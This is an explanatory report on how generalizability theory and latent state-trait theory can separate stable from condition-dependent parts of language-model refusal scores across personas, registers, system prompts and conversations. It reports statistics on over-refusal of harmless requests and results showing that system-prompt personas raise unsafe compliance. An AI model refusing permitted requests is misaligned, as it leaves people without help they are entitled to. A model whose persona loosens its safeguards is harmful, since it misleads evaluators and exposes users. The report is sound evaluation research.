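# How Much of a Language Model's Refusal Behaviour Is Stable Across Personas, Registers and Prompt Conditions

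## What a refusal score records and what can change it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build chatbots on these models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or instructions for building a weapon. To measure how well this training worked, developers, academic groups and government institutes send a model a set of harmful requests and calculate the percentage it refuses. This refusal score appears in public rankings and in the safety documents that accompany new models, and it can influence whether a company releases a model.

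That percentage usually comes from testing the model under one set of conditions. The same model may respond differently when an app has told it to play a character, when the user writes in slang, or when the request arrives in the tenth message of a conversation. Anyone who relies on a refusal score therefore needs to know how much of it is due to the model and how much to the test conditions. Psychologists have long had the same problem with exams and questionnaires, and they developed most of the tools for dealing with it.

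### How an evaluation produces a score

An evaluation starts with a list of requests, called items. The evaluator sends each item to the model, sometimes with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that an app's operator writes and the user normally doesn't see. The evaluator may send the same item several times, because models usually pick their words partly at random and their responses can vary. A judge labels each response as a refusal, safe or unsafe, and the evaluator averages the labels. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches for phrases like "I cannot", or a second language model. Automated evaluations often use a language model, according to NAAIMES (2026), the international network of AI measurement institutes.

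Evaluators make different choices at each of these steps. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight benchmarks (published sets of items with a prescribed scoring method) on as many as 192 models. They asked each item once, capped the length of the response, and scored it with the judge prescribed by the benchmark's makers. AdvBench (520 items) used text matching, HarmBench (296 usable items) used a language model, and SORRY-Bench (438 items) used a language model trained specially for scoring. The benchmarks therefore count slightly different events as refusals.

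### Refusal, unsafe compliance and false refusal

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The unsafe compliance rate, which papers often call the attack success rate, is the share that it answers unsafely. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model can engage with a harmful request without producing anything harmful. For example, a model asked to defend a prejudice might explain why the evidence contradicts it.

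False refusal means declining a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. The experiments in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggest that stock refusal sentences in the training examples contribute significantly to false refusal.

A program that refused every message would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. A real model can refuse many harmless requests and still comply with harmful ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and used two language models to label each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. On the OR-Bench benchmark, the Indian model Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless requests and gave unsafe responses to 11.70% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both, at 0.80% and 0.16%.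 Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.032).

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a much stronger link among 134 models. Those that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.77 in absolute value. The difference probably comes in part from what each team counted. Benchmarks of harmful requests generally count any refusal as a success, so a model that refuses readily scores higher. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content, and several of their models produced almost none whether they refused often or seldom. On either result, a high refusal rate is weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that refuses whenever it detects alarming words can also have a high rate.

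Some developers now use harm rather than refusal as their main measure. The primary metric in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow, and a separate test measures false refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a harmless response rate, the share of responses that did not facilitate the requested harm. In the transcripts, Anthropic's staff saw that Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request and then gave adjacent practical detail. A rule that matches the phrase "I cannot" would score such responses as refusals, but Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many of them. A harmless response rate of 95% therefore does not mean that the model refused 95% of requests.

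### Conditions, personas, registers and temperature

A condition is one setting in which an evaluator gives the model the items. If someone asks a bank's chatbot a question about overdraft fees, then asks the same model the same question with no system prompt, they have tested it under two conditions.

Conditions can differ in persona and register. A persona can be a character or role given to the model, as when a language-learning app has it play a waiter in Paris, or an identity that the prompt attributes to the user, as when a message begins "I'm a nurse". Register is the variety of language that suits a situation. "Please advise on the disposal of expired medication" and "what do i do w old pills" are the same request in different registers.

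Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each next word, so its answers vary more at higher temperatures. Evaluators often set it to zero to make their results repeatable. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. A model that would decline a request six times in ten at an ordinary temperature may decline it every time at zero.

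Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) imagines true/false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one, so its average score is two thirds. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly when that chance is above one half and incorrectly when it is below, so the average rises to three quarters. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores less variable. This report counts temperature as part of the condition.

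This report also borrows the terms "trait" and "state" from psychology. A model's trait is the part of its refusal behaviour that stays the same across conditions and conversations, and its state is the part that depends on the present condition or conversation. Similarly, a punctual person who arrives late on the day of a rail strike is still punctual, and the lateness belongs to that day's state. Neither term implies that the model has an inner life.

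### Shifts and reversals

Suppose an evaluator tests two models, A and B, first with plain requests and then with the same requests with a user persona added. The table gives invented refusal rates, in per cent, for two possible outcomes.

| | Plain request | With user persona | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First outcome:** model A | 96 | 90 | 93 |
| **First outcome:** model B | 92 | 86 | 89 |
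| **Second outcome:** model A | 96 | 86 | 91 |
| **Second outcome:** model B | 92 | 90 | 91 |

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is by averaging their squared distances from the mean. In both outcomes the four scores have a mean of 91 and a variance of 13, but the sources of that variance differ.

In the first outcome, the persona lowers each model's score by six points. The average shift across the models is the main effect of the condition. The two conditions average 94 and 88, each three points from the overall mean, so the condition accounts for three squared, or 9, of the total variance of 13. The other 4 comes from the main effect of the model. A scores four points higher than B in both conditions, so their averages, 93 and 89, are each two points from the mean.

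In the second outcome, the persona still lowers scores by six points on average, so the condition still accounts for a variance of 9. But A loses ten points and B only two, which puts B ahead under the persona. The models now have equal averages across the two conditions, so no variance comes from a steady difference between them. The remaining variance of 4 is interaction, meaning a difference between models that changes from one condition to another. These parts are called variance components in generalizability theory, a method for analysing test scores. An evaluator who tested only plain requests would see 96 and 92 in both outcomes and could not tell them apart.

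Published scores show that test conditions can change both models' scores and their ranking. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested models in 16 policy areas and seven languages, once with no system prompt and once as they run on its consumer site, claude.ai. With no system prompt, Claude Opus 5 had a harmless response rate of 96.34% and Fable 5.1 had 94.67%. On claude.ai both rates were higher, but Fable 5.1 led with 99.53% to Opus 5's 98.54%. The gap between the models exceeds the reported margins of error in each condition, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal. False refusals also rose on claude.ai, from 0% to 0.34% for Fable 5.1 and from 0.09% to 0.47% for Opus 5.

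The cause of the reversal is harder to identify. When Anthropic first published the Opus 5 figures, in July 2026, it had run the claude.ai test with Opus 5's own system prompt. It had also averaged the other score over runs with and without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, whereas Fable 5.1 always runs with thinking on. The two conditions therefore differ in more than the presence of a system prompt. A condition can also change between reports while keeping the same name. An older model, Claude Fable 5, scored 98.51% on claude.ai in the July card and 99.54% in the September one, which Anthropic attributes to routine updates to the evaluation. This change is about as large as the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on claude.ai.

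### What the usual confidence interval counts

Careful evaluators print a margin of error beside the score, and a reader could easily suppose that it allows for all of this. Usually it allows only for the choice of items. Miller sets out the reasoning. The items in a test stand for a much larger population of items that the evaluator might have drawn, and another draw would have given a slightly different score. When each response counts as either a refusal or not, the standard error, which is the typical size of that difference, is

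√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of items refused and n is the number of items. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. A model that declines 475 of 500 harmful requests gets an interval from 93.1% to 96.9%.

The formula has no term for personas, registers or system prompts. An evaluator who has tested only one condition could not add such a term, because measuring the spread between conditions requires at least two.

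Adding items can make a confidence interval more likely to miss the true refusal rate. Suppose that half of model A's real users in the first outcome above write with the persona, so that its true refusal rate is 93%. An evaluator who tests 100 plain requests and finds 96% refused gets an interval from 92.2% to 99.8%, which includes the true rate. With 5,000 plain requests, the interval shrinks to between 95.5% and 96.5% and excludes it. Messing found the same pattern in simulations: adding items does not reduce the variance from the prompt and the judge, so the intervals miss the true value more and more often. On real safety-classification data, where disagreement between judges was the largest source of variance, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so about 80% of the time. Of six well-known benchmarks that Messing checked, three come with intervals that account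 for the sampling of items, and none accounts for the wording of the prompt or the temperature.

The remedy starts with stating what the score is supposed to represent. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, which needs a wider interval. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, extends that universe beyond questions to the judges and occasions that an evaluator might have used. A universe of conditions extends it further, to all the settings in which someone expects a claim about the model to hold.

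### Ranking claims and level claims

People mostly want a refusal score to support one of two claims. A company choosing between two models wants to make a ranking claim, that model A refuses more than model B. A regulator or safety team enforcing a threshold needs a level claim, such as that a model refuses at least 95% of requests of a given kind.

A ranking of two models can hold even when a condition shifts both models' scores (a main effect). Miller recommends comparing the models item by item, which removes their shared difficulty from the difference between them. The same subtraction removes a shift that the condition causes in both. In the first invented outcome, A leads by four points in every column. The ranking can change when the condition affects the two models differently (an interaction). In the second outcome, A goes from four points ahead to four points behind. The subtraction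 also works only if both models took the same test. OpenAI warns readers against comparing its new scores with those in its older system cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed since.

A claim about one model's score level has no such protection, because there is no second model to subtract and every shift changes the score. In the first outcome, model A passes a 95% threshold with plain requests and fails it with the persona, though its lead over B stays the same. Fable 5.1 is a real case near the threshold, if the threshold is a 95% harmless response rate. Without a system prompt it scores 94.67%, which is just below the threshold but within the 0.73-point margin of error, so it is unclear whether it passes. On claude.ai it scores 99.53% and passes easily.

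The phrase "such requests" also needs a definition. OpenAI built its main test around conversations that its existing models had handled poorly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. "At least 95%" could mean the average across conditions or the rate in the worst one. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests in nine conditions and 70% in a tenth averages 96.1%, but someone looking for a harmful answer can keep changing the condition until they reach the tenth.

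## How generalizability theory divides a refusal score

An evaluator who tests several models under several conditions can use generalizability theory, or G theory, to estimate how much of the variation in refusal scores comes from the models, how much from the conditions, and how much from interactions between the two. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and colleagues developed the theory for psychological and educational tests and set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a standard reference for the formulas.

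Older test theory treats a score as the sum of a true score and an error. When a student does badly, that single error term combines the effects of a harsh examiner and an unlucky choice of questions. G theory gives each source of error its own variance component. It also replaces the true score with a universe score, which is the average score a model would get across all the conditions a claim covers. *Beyond classical metrics*, a guide for researchers who record the brain's electrical responses, explains that the name changed because any observed score belongs to many possible universes, and its reliability depends on which one the researcher has in mind.

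### Designing a G study

A G study estimates the variance components. The evaluator first chooses the object of measurement, which is what the evaluator wants to tell apart using the scores. For a refusal score, this is usually the model. Everything else that varies, such as persona, register, item or judge, is a facet. The same variable can have either role. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses language models to mark short texts by language learners. The texts are the object of measurement, so differences between models count as error. In a safety evaluation, the evaluator wants to find those differences.

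The next choice is whether to cross or nest the conditions. In a crossed design, every model receives every item under every persona. In a nested design, some conditions occur only inside others. An evaluator who collects 100 formal requests and 100 different requests in slang has nested the items within registers, because no item appears in both. Nesting often takes fewer resources, but it merges some of the components. *Measuring medical students' professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum* describes a course where the tutors who rated students were nested within four occasions. The analysis could estimate how the students' relative scores changed between occasions, but not how they changed between tutors.

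The evaluator also has to decide whether each facet is random or fixed. A facet is random if another set of conditions of the same size would have served just as well, and fixed if the tested conditions are the only ones that matter. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* treats the rater as a fixed facet with two conditions, the older adult and a proxy. A bank whose chatbot will only ever have three personas can treat persona as fixed. A developer who claims that a model is safe under any persona an app might give it has to treat persona as random. In a middle case, the universe of conditions is larger than the sample but still finite. *Increasing dependability of caregiver implementation fidelity estimates in early intervention* treats the daily routines in which researchers observed caregivers as a sample from a universe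 of six.

A model's peculiar reaction to one of the tested personas adds to its universe score if persona is fixed, because the reaction is then part of what the evaluator wants to know, but it counts as error if persona is random. The choice also affects the generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliably a design ranks the objects of measurement. In Kishore's simulated data, treating the set of three models as fixed raised the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure supports only a claim about what those three models would judge.

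### The model-by-condition equation

The simplest useful G study crosses M models with C conditions and has one score in each cell, such as a refusal rate. The score of model m in condition c is the sum of four parts:

X(m,c) = μ + a(m) + b(c) + e(m,c)

Here μ is the overall mean, a(m) is the amount by which model m differs from that mean on average, and b(c) is the amount by which condition c shifts all the models. The residual, e(m,c), is whatever is left over in that cell. It combines the interaction between model and condition with chance error, and one score per cell is not enough to separate them. If the effects are independent of each other, their variances add up:

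total variance = σ²(m) + σ²(c) + σ²(mc)

The variance of the models' averages overestimates σ²(m), because each average also contains some of the residual. The mean of C residuals has a variance of σ²(mc)/C, so the models' averages have a variance of σ²(m) + σ²(mc)/C. The condition effects don't add to this variance, because every model is tested under the same conditions.

G studies therefore start from mean squares. The mean square for models, MS(m), is C times the sample variance of the models' averages. The mean square for conditions, MS(c), is M times the sample variance of the conditions' averages. The residual mean square, MS(mc), is the sum of the squared residuals divided by (M − 1)(C − 1). The table gives the expected value of each mean square and the estimator found by solving for the corresponding variance component. Stanford AIMS Lab derives the same formulas for people answering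 exam questions.

| Source | Expected mean square | Estimator of the component |
|---|---|---|
| Model | σ²(mc) + C × σ²(m) | [MS(m) − MS(mc)] / C |
| Condition | σ²(mc) + M × σ²(c) | [MS(c) − MS(mc)] / M |
| Residual | σ²(mc) | MS(mc) |

In the first outcome for the invented refusal rates of models A and B, where a user persona lowered both rates by six points, the variance estimates are 8 for models, 18 for conditions and 0 for the residual. The first two are twice the earlier figures of 4 and 9, which described only the two models and two conditions in the table. A G study treats those models and conditions as samples from larger groups, so it divides by one less than their number, which here means one instead of two.

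In the second outcome, where the models swapped places, the estimates are 10 for conditions, 16 for the residual and −8 for models. A true variance cannot be negative, but the estimate for models is below zero because their averages happened to be equal, when an interaction this large would normally make them differ by chance. Evaluators usually replace a negative estimate with zero, although always doing so makes the estimates too high on average.

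Messing uses restricted maximum likelihood, a fitting method that keeps variance estimates from falling below zero. He notes that estimates of exactly zero are routine when the true variance is small, and recommends reporting them openly. A zero often means only that the study was too small to detect the component. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a small G study of real safety scores, reports a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.879 for its generalizability coefficient, which is too wide to settle much.

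### Adding items, registers and repeats

A table of refusal rates averages over the requests, so an evaluator who also wants to study the requests has to analyse individual responses. Suppose the evaluator rewrites each of I requests in R registers and sends every version to every model K times. The total variance then has eight components.

| Component | What produces it |
|---|---|
| σ²(m) | Some models refuse more than others overall |
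| σ²(r) | Models in general refuse more in some registers |
| σ²(i) | Some requests get more refusals than others |
| σ²(mr) | The gap between models changes with the register |
| σ²(mi) | Models differ over which requests they refuse |
| σ²(ri) | A change of register matters more for some requests |
| σ²(mri) | A model reacts unusually to one request in one register |
| σ²(k) | A model responds differently to the same message |

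The estimators follow the same logic with more terms. For models:

σ²(m) = [MS(m) − MS(mr) − MS(mi) + MS(mri)] / (R × I × K)

Subtracting the mean squares for the two interactions removes the smaller components that they share twice, so the formula adds MS(mri) back once.

Repeats separate σ²(mri) from σ²(k). If the evaluator sends a request in slang only once and the model refuses, the refusal could be a consistent reaction to that wording or a chance result. When the outcome is yes or no, the chance part has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of refusing that message. This variance is 0.24 when p is 60% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so repeats are most useful for borderline requests.

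If each request appears in only one register, σ²(i) merges with σ²(ri), and σ²(mi) merges with σ²(mri). A low refusal rate for slang might then come from the slang itself or from the particular requests written in it. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, analysed an exam with this structure. Thirty test-takers each did two tasks of one type and two of another, and human and AI raters marked them all. They treated task type as fixed and estimated a separate set of components for each type. An evaluator with one set of requests in newspaper prose and another in casual messages could do the same to learn whether the models' ranking is equally reliable in both.

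The mean-square formulas assume a complete grid of scores, but real evaluations have gaps, for example where a judge's output was unreadable. Restricted maximum likelihood can handle these gaps. On Kishore's complete grid, it matched the mean-square estimates to three decimal places, and deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no variance component by more than 0.001.

### Twenty-five personas and four models

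Published safety scores rarely cover every combination of model and condition, but those in *Persona Non Grata* (2026) do. Li, Yang and colleagues tested four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Gemma-3-27B from Google, and Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B from Alibaba. They gave each model 25 personas, each in its own system prompt of about 50 words.

The team built the personas from the Big Five, a widely used set of personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Ten personas had one trait set high or low and the rest moderate. Another ten combined several traits, four represented callous or manipulative personality types, and one was neutral.

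Under each persona, the model received about 380 harmful requests from published benchmarks, in eight subject areas including medicine, privacy and misinformation. The team ran every combination three times at temperature 0. The judge was Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The scores are rates of unsafe compliance, so higher numbers are worse.

Li and colleagues checked the judge in two ways. Three people independently labelled 100 responses from Llama-3.1-8B and agreed substantially, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). On another 1,500 responses, Llama Guard 3 matched the majority verdict of three automated judges 90.5% of the time, but it was one of the three, which makes agreement more likely. The labels also seem imperfect, because 38% of the responses labelled unsafe in the violence category were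 refusals.

Li and colleagues compared the variance between personas with the variance between repeated runs, but only for Llama-3.1-8B. The decomposition below covers all four models and is this report's own calculation from the system-prompt scores in their published tables.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component | Share of total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
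| Persona | 24 | 0.0723 | 0.0169 | 67% | 13 points |
| Model | 3 | 0.0925 | 0.0035 | 14% | 6 points |
| Residual | 72 | 0.0047 | 0.0047 | 19% | 7 points |

Models have the largest mean square but the smallest variance component, because their mean square includes that component 25 times, once for each persona, while the mean square for personas includes the persona component only four times.

The persona was by far the largest source of variation, and most of its effect was common to all four models. Li and colleagues likewise report that the personas ranked similarly from safest to riskiest on every model, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. The variance components give a typical correlation of 0.0169 / (0.0169 + 0.0047), or 0.78, close to the 0.77 average of the six published correlations.

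Differences this large make a claim about a model's absolute refusal rate almost worthless if it is based on one persona. The four models' unsafe compliance rates ranged from 2.8% to 10.7% with the neutral persona, and from 16.7% to 30.8% when averaged over all 25 personas.

A ranking of models isn't affected by a shift they all share, but it can still fail. The residual component is larger than the model component, so the gap between two models under any one persona depends more on that persona than on a steady difference between the models. For example, the overall mean rate of unsafe compliance is 24.9%. Llama-3.1-8B averages 8.2 points below that and the low-extraversion persona averages 8.0 points below it, so together these predict a rate of about 9% for Llama under this persona. The actual rate was 20.9%. For Gemma-3-27B, the predicted rate is about 23% and the actual rate was 13.8%.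 Gemma complied unsafely almost twice as often as Llama on average, but Llama had the higher rate under this persona and two others.

### How far the persona result extends

The model component is very uncertain because it is estimated from only four models. A standard approximation that assumes normally distributed model effects gives a 95% interval of about 0.001 to 0.05. If the other two components are as estimated, the models' share of the total could be between 4% and 70%.

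Two of the four models also come from the Qwen family and behave alike, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This makes the residual look smaller than it would among unrelated models. Leaving out either Qwen model lowers the share for personas to between 57% and 59%, and raises the shares for models and the residual to about 19% and 22%, or slightly more.

Li and colleagues chose extreme settings of each trait, rather than a random sample of personas, to make effects easier to detect. This presumably made the persona component larger than it would be for the personas in ordinary apps. The choice of personas also affects the other components. With only the ten single-trait personas, the persona share is still 67%, but the residual rises to 31% and the models' share drops from 14% to under 2%, so an evaluator who had used only those ten would have found almost no steady difference between the models.

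Each score in the tables is an average over about 380 items. By the usual formula for sampling error, the choice of items should add no more than about 0.0004 to the residual of 0.0047, so most of the residual is probably a real interaction between model and persona. But averaging across subject areas hides other interactions. Across personas, Gemma-3-27B gave unsafe responses to 57.8% of misinformation requests and Qwen3.5-9B to 13.5%, while for violence Gemma's rate was the lower of the two, at 22.7% compared with 46.2%. A G study of the individual responses would count this as an interaction between model and subject area.

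The method of giving the model its persona is another facet, which the decomposition holds constant. When Li and colleagues added five harmless example dialogues in the persona's voice, the average unsafe compliance rate over the 24 non-neutral personas fell from 31.6% to 2.8% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 25.2% to 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma went from the highest rate of the four models to the lowest. The ranking of personas by risk also changed when the team created the personas by altering the models' internal activations instead of writing a prompt.

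### Why agreement between repeated runs is not enough

The three repeated runs in *Persona Non Grata* agreed almost perfectly. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance due to lasting differences between the tested settings, was above 0.988 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B and effectively 1 for Qwen3.5-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the variance between personas was about 80 times the variance between runs.

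This agreement rules out chance as the main source of the residual, but it does not measure agreement across personas, because every repeat used the same persona. At temperature 0, the three runs are nearly identical. A model could score 3% in all three runs under one persona and 40% in all three under another, and its repeated runs would still agree perfectly.

In Kishore's simulation, three models marked 120 texts using four wordings of the instructions, five times each. Repeated runs of the same model with the same wording had a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94, but the generalizability coefficient for a single run was only 0.74 once the choice of model and wording counted as error. Anything peculiar to one model and one wording recurs in every run, so it counts as signal when runs are compared. For the same reason, using five runs instead of one raised the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78.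 Projections like this, which evaluators make from the estimated variance components, are called D studies.

### The scale problem for yes-or-no outcomes

All the components so far are on the probability scale, where the difference between refusal rates of 48% and 52% counts the same as the difference between 95% and 99%. Many statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes instead use log-odds, which here means the natural logarithm of the ratio of refused to non-refused requests. On this scale 48% and 52% are 0.16 apart, while 95% and 99% are 1.65 apart, about ten times as far. Differences near 0% or 100% therefore make up a larger share of the variance on the log-odds scale than on the probability scale.

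Messing found that variance estimates can depend heavily on whether the model is linear or logistic. Three language models judged whether 141 responses to safety prompts were safe, and about 94% of the verdicts were "safe". In a linear model, which works with probabilities, the judges' disagreements over particular items accounted for 44% of the variance. In a logistic model, which works with log-odds, the same data gave 87%, and the residual fell from 28.5% to 1.8%.

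Part of the reason is that the logistic model fixes its residual variance at π²/3, or about 3.3, regardless of the size of the other components. If 3.3 is only 1.8% of the total, the total must be about 180. A spread this wide probably comes from items on which a judge gave the same verdict nearly every time, because log-odds grow without limit in magnitude as a rate approaches 0% or 100%. Messing also analysed a task in which judges compared two political texts, and the same component made up about 38% of the total on both scales. The lopsided rate of "safe" verdicts is therefore more likely to have caused the jump than the logistic model alone.

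The choice of scale depends on the purpose. Estimating how many more unsafe responses to expect per thousand requests requires the probability scale. Messing prefers this scale because it allows such direct interpretation and makes projections to other designs simpler. Log-odds may be better for testing whether a persona has the same effect on a cautious model as on a permissive one, because the refusal rate of a model that already refuses 99% of requests can rise by at most one percentage point.

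The persona scores are much less sensitive to this choice. Converting all 100 unsafe compliance rates to log-odds and repeating the calculation gives shares of 71% for personas, 15% for models and 14% for the residual, compared with 67%, 14% and 19% before. All of those rates were between 2.7% and 53.3%. The shares could differ much more between the two scales for models that refuse nearly every harmful request, so a percentage of variance means little unless the evaluator also reports the scale and the average refusal rate.

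## Separating a stable tendency from conversational state

Requests to a chatbot often follow several earlier messages, which can change whether the model refuses. In generalizability theory, the conversation would be one more facet. Psychologists also developed latent state-trait theory to separate a lasting tendency from the effect of the present situation and from measurement error.

### Trait, state and error

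Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed the theory for people who answer the same questions on several occasions. For a refusal score, the model takes the place of the person and the conversation takes the place of the occasion:

score = trait + state + error

Steyer, Mayer and colleagues (2015), in *A Theory of States and Traits—Revised*, defined states and traits in terms of probability. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* writes the definitions as averages. The trait is a person's average score over all situations. The state is the difference between that average and the average they would get if they could repeat the test endlessly in a particular situation. Error is the remaining part of the observed score.

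Suppose a model refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests on average across conversations, but would average 80% in one long conversation. Its trait is 90%, and its state in that conversation is −10 percentage points. If a single test in that conversation gives 83%, the error is +3 points. In the revised theory, a trait belongs to a person at a particular time, so it can change. This suits language models because companies often update a model without changing its name.

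Three ratios describe how much each part contributes to the variance of the scores. Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, define them as follows:

consistency = trait variance / total variance

occasion specificity = state variance / total variance

reliability = consistency + occasion specificity

Reliability can therefore be high even when consistency is low. A benchmark might precisely measure how a model behaves in one conversation and still poorly predict how it behaves in general.

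### What repeated measurements are needed

An evaluator needs several conversations per model to separate trait from state, and more than one measurement in each conversation to separate state from error. Suppose the evaluator gives many models two equally difficult sets of harmful requests in each of several conversations. The table uses invented figures. Covariance measures how much two scores rise and fall together across the models.

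| Quantity | What it contains | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the scores on one set | trait + state + error | 100 |
| Covariance of the two sets in the same conversation | trait + state | 90 |
| Covariance of the two sets in different conversations | trait | 60 |

Subtraction gives a trait variance of 60, a state variance of 30 and an error variance of 10, so consistency is 0.60, occasion specificity is 0.30 and reliability is 0.90. With only one set per conversation, the evaluator could estimate the trait variance but could not split the remaining 40 into state and error. Two sets in a single conversation would be enough to estimate the error variance, but the evaluator could not tell how much of the remaining 90 was trait.

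This arithmetic assumes that the trait and the state affect both sets equally and that the errors are unrelated. Nacke and Mayer relax the first assumption by estimating a separate weight for each item, though they hold those weights constant over time.

Separating a stable tendency from conversational state is in some ways easier with a language model than with a person. Answering one set of questions may change how a person answers the next. With a model, an evaluator can save the conversation and send each item to a separate copy of it, so that no item affects another. The evaluator can also send the same item to many copies to measure chance variation directly.

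The choice of conversations affects what the state component measures. Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, distinguish random situations, whose features the researcher neither knows nor controls, from fixed situations, which the researcher defines in advance. With random situations, the state component mixes the average effect of a situation with each person's own reaction to it. Separating the two requires several fixed situations, each measured at least twice. In their example, 425 people rated their own negative emotions online and offline, twice, about 11 days apart. An evaluator could likewise measure a model's refusals at least twice after each of two fixed conversation histories, such as a friendly chat and an argument.

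The number of language models is a harder limit. Tinhof and Mayer's full statistical model, which also covers different measurement methods, generally needs 300 to 500 participants. The largest study of safety benchmarks described so far, by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, had at most 192 models, and most studies have fewer than 20. More occasions can partly make up for a small sample, and conversations with a model are easy to collect. Even so, most evaluators will have to settle for simpler estimates of the variance components.

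### Distributions and if-then profiles

Latent state-trait theory reduces a person's lasting tendency to an average. Two other ideas from personality psychology keep more detail. William Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of states, so an extraverted person is outgoing more often than other people but still has plenty of quiet moments. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) describes the later version of this idea, Whole Trait Theory, in which momentary states vary around a stable level.

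Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda instead looked for consistent links between situations and a person's behaviour. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) explains their "if...then..." patterns with the example of someone who becomes anxious if they are under stress. Someone else might be calm under stress and anxious at parties. The two could have the same average anxiety, but anyone who knew their patterns could predict when each would be anxious.

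Two models could both refuse 90% of harmful requests on average, while one stays between 88% and 92% in every conversation and the other ranges from 60% to 100%. Fleeson's approach would record this difference in spread. Mischel and Shoda's would also record which conversations bring the second model down to 60%, which a developer would need to know to fix the problem.

### The trait share depends on the conditions tested

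A trait share depends on the chosen conditions as much as on the models. Across the 25 personas that Li and colleagues tested, steady differences between models accounted for about 14% of the variance in unsafe compliance. If the test had included only the neutral persona and the five with one socially desirable trait (high openness, conscientiousness, extraversion or agreeableness, or low neuroticism), the models' share would be about 45%, with about 25% for personas and 30% for the residual. The 45%, 25% and 30% figures are this report's own calculation from the same published scores.

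Both calculations use the same models and responses. The six personas resemble the polite assistants in many business apps, so 45% is the more relevant figure for a company that writes its own system prompts. A company that lets customers invent any character needs a figure based on a wider range of personas. Neither figure is precise, because there are only four models. For the six personas, the models account for about 60% of the variance that remains after removing the personas' average effects, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 20% to 96%.

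Published shares of variance for other kinds of behaviour need the same care. *EigenBench* (2025) scored how well models' behaviour fits a set of values, using five models with five personas each (neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate). The persona explained 79% of the variance and the model 21%. *EigenBench* takes the model's share as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. That share probably depends on how extreme the personas are, with milder ones raising it. Because the two shares add up to 100%, there is also no separate figure for the interaction between model and persona.

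In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, then gave the models a symptom questionnaire. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in scores and the choice of model for 0.3%. The personas were meant to differ in the symptoms the questionnaire measures, and average scores ranged from 1.2 to 29.0 on a 36-point scale, so differences between models were unlikely to account for a large share.

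### Equally safe models produce a low coefficient

The generalizability coefficient compares the differences between models with the noise in the scores. For an average over n conditions it is

G = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mc)/n]

where σ²(m) is the variance component for models and σ²(mc) is the residual. Suppose the models' true refusal rates have a standard deviation of only half a point, and the residual has a standard deviation of one point. With one condition, G is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.20. If the true rates instead had a standard deviation of ten points, with the same residual, G would be 100 / 101, or 0.99. Each model is equally steady in both cases.

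A low coefficient therefore means that the scores cannot rank these models reliably, but it does not show that any model is erratic. The same is true of consistency in latent state-trait theory, because its numerator is also the variance between individuals. If every model's long-run refusal rate for harmful requests were exactly 99% in every conversation, consistency would be zero.

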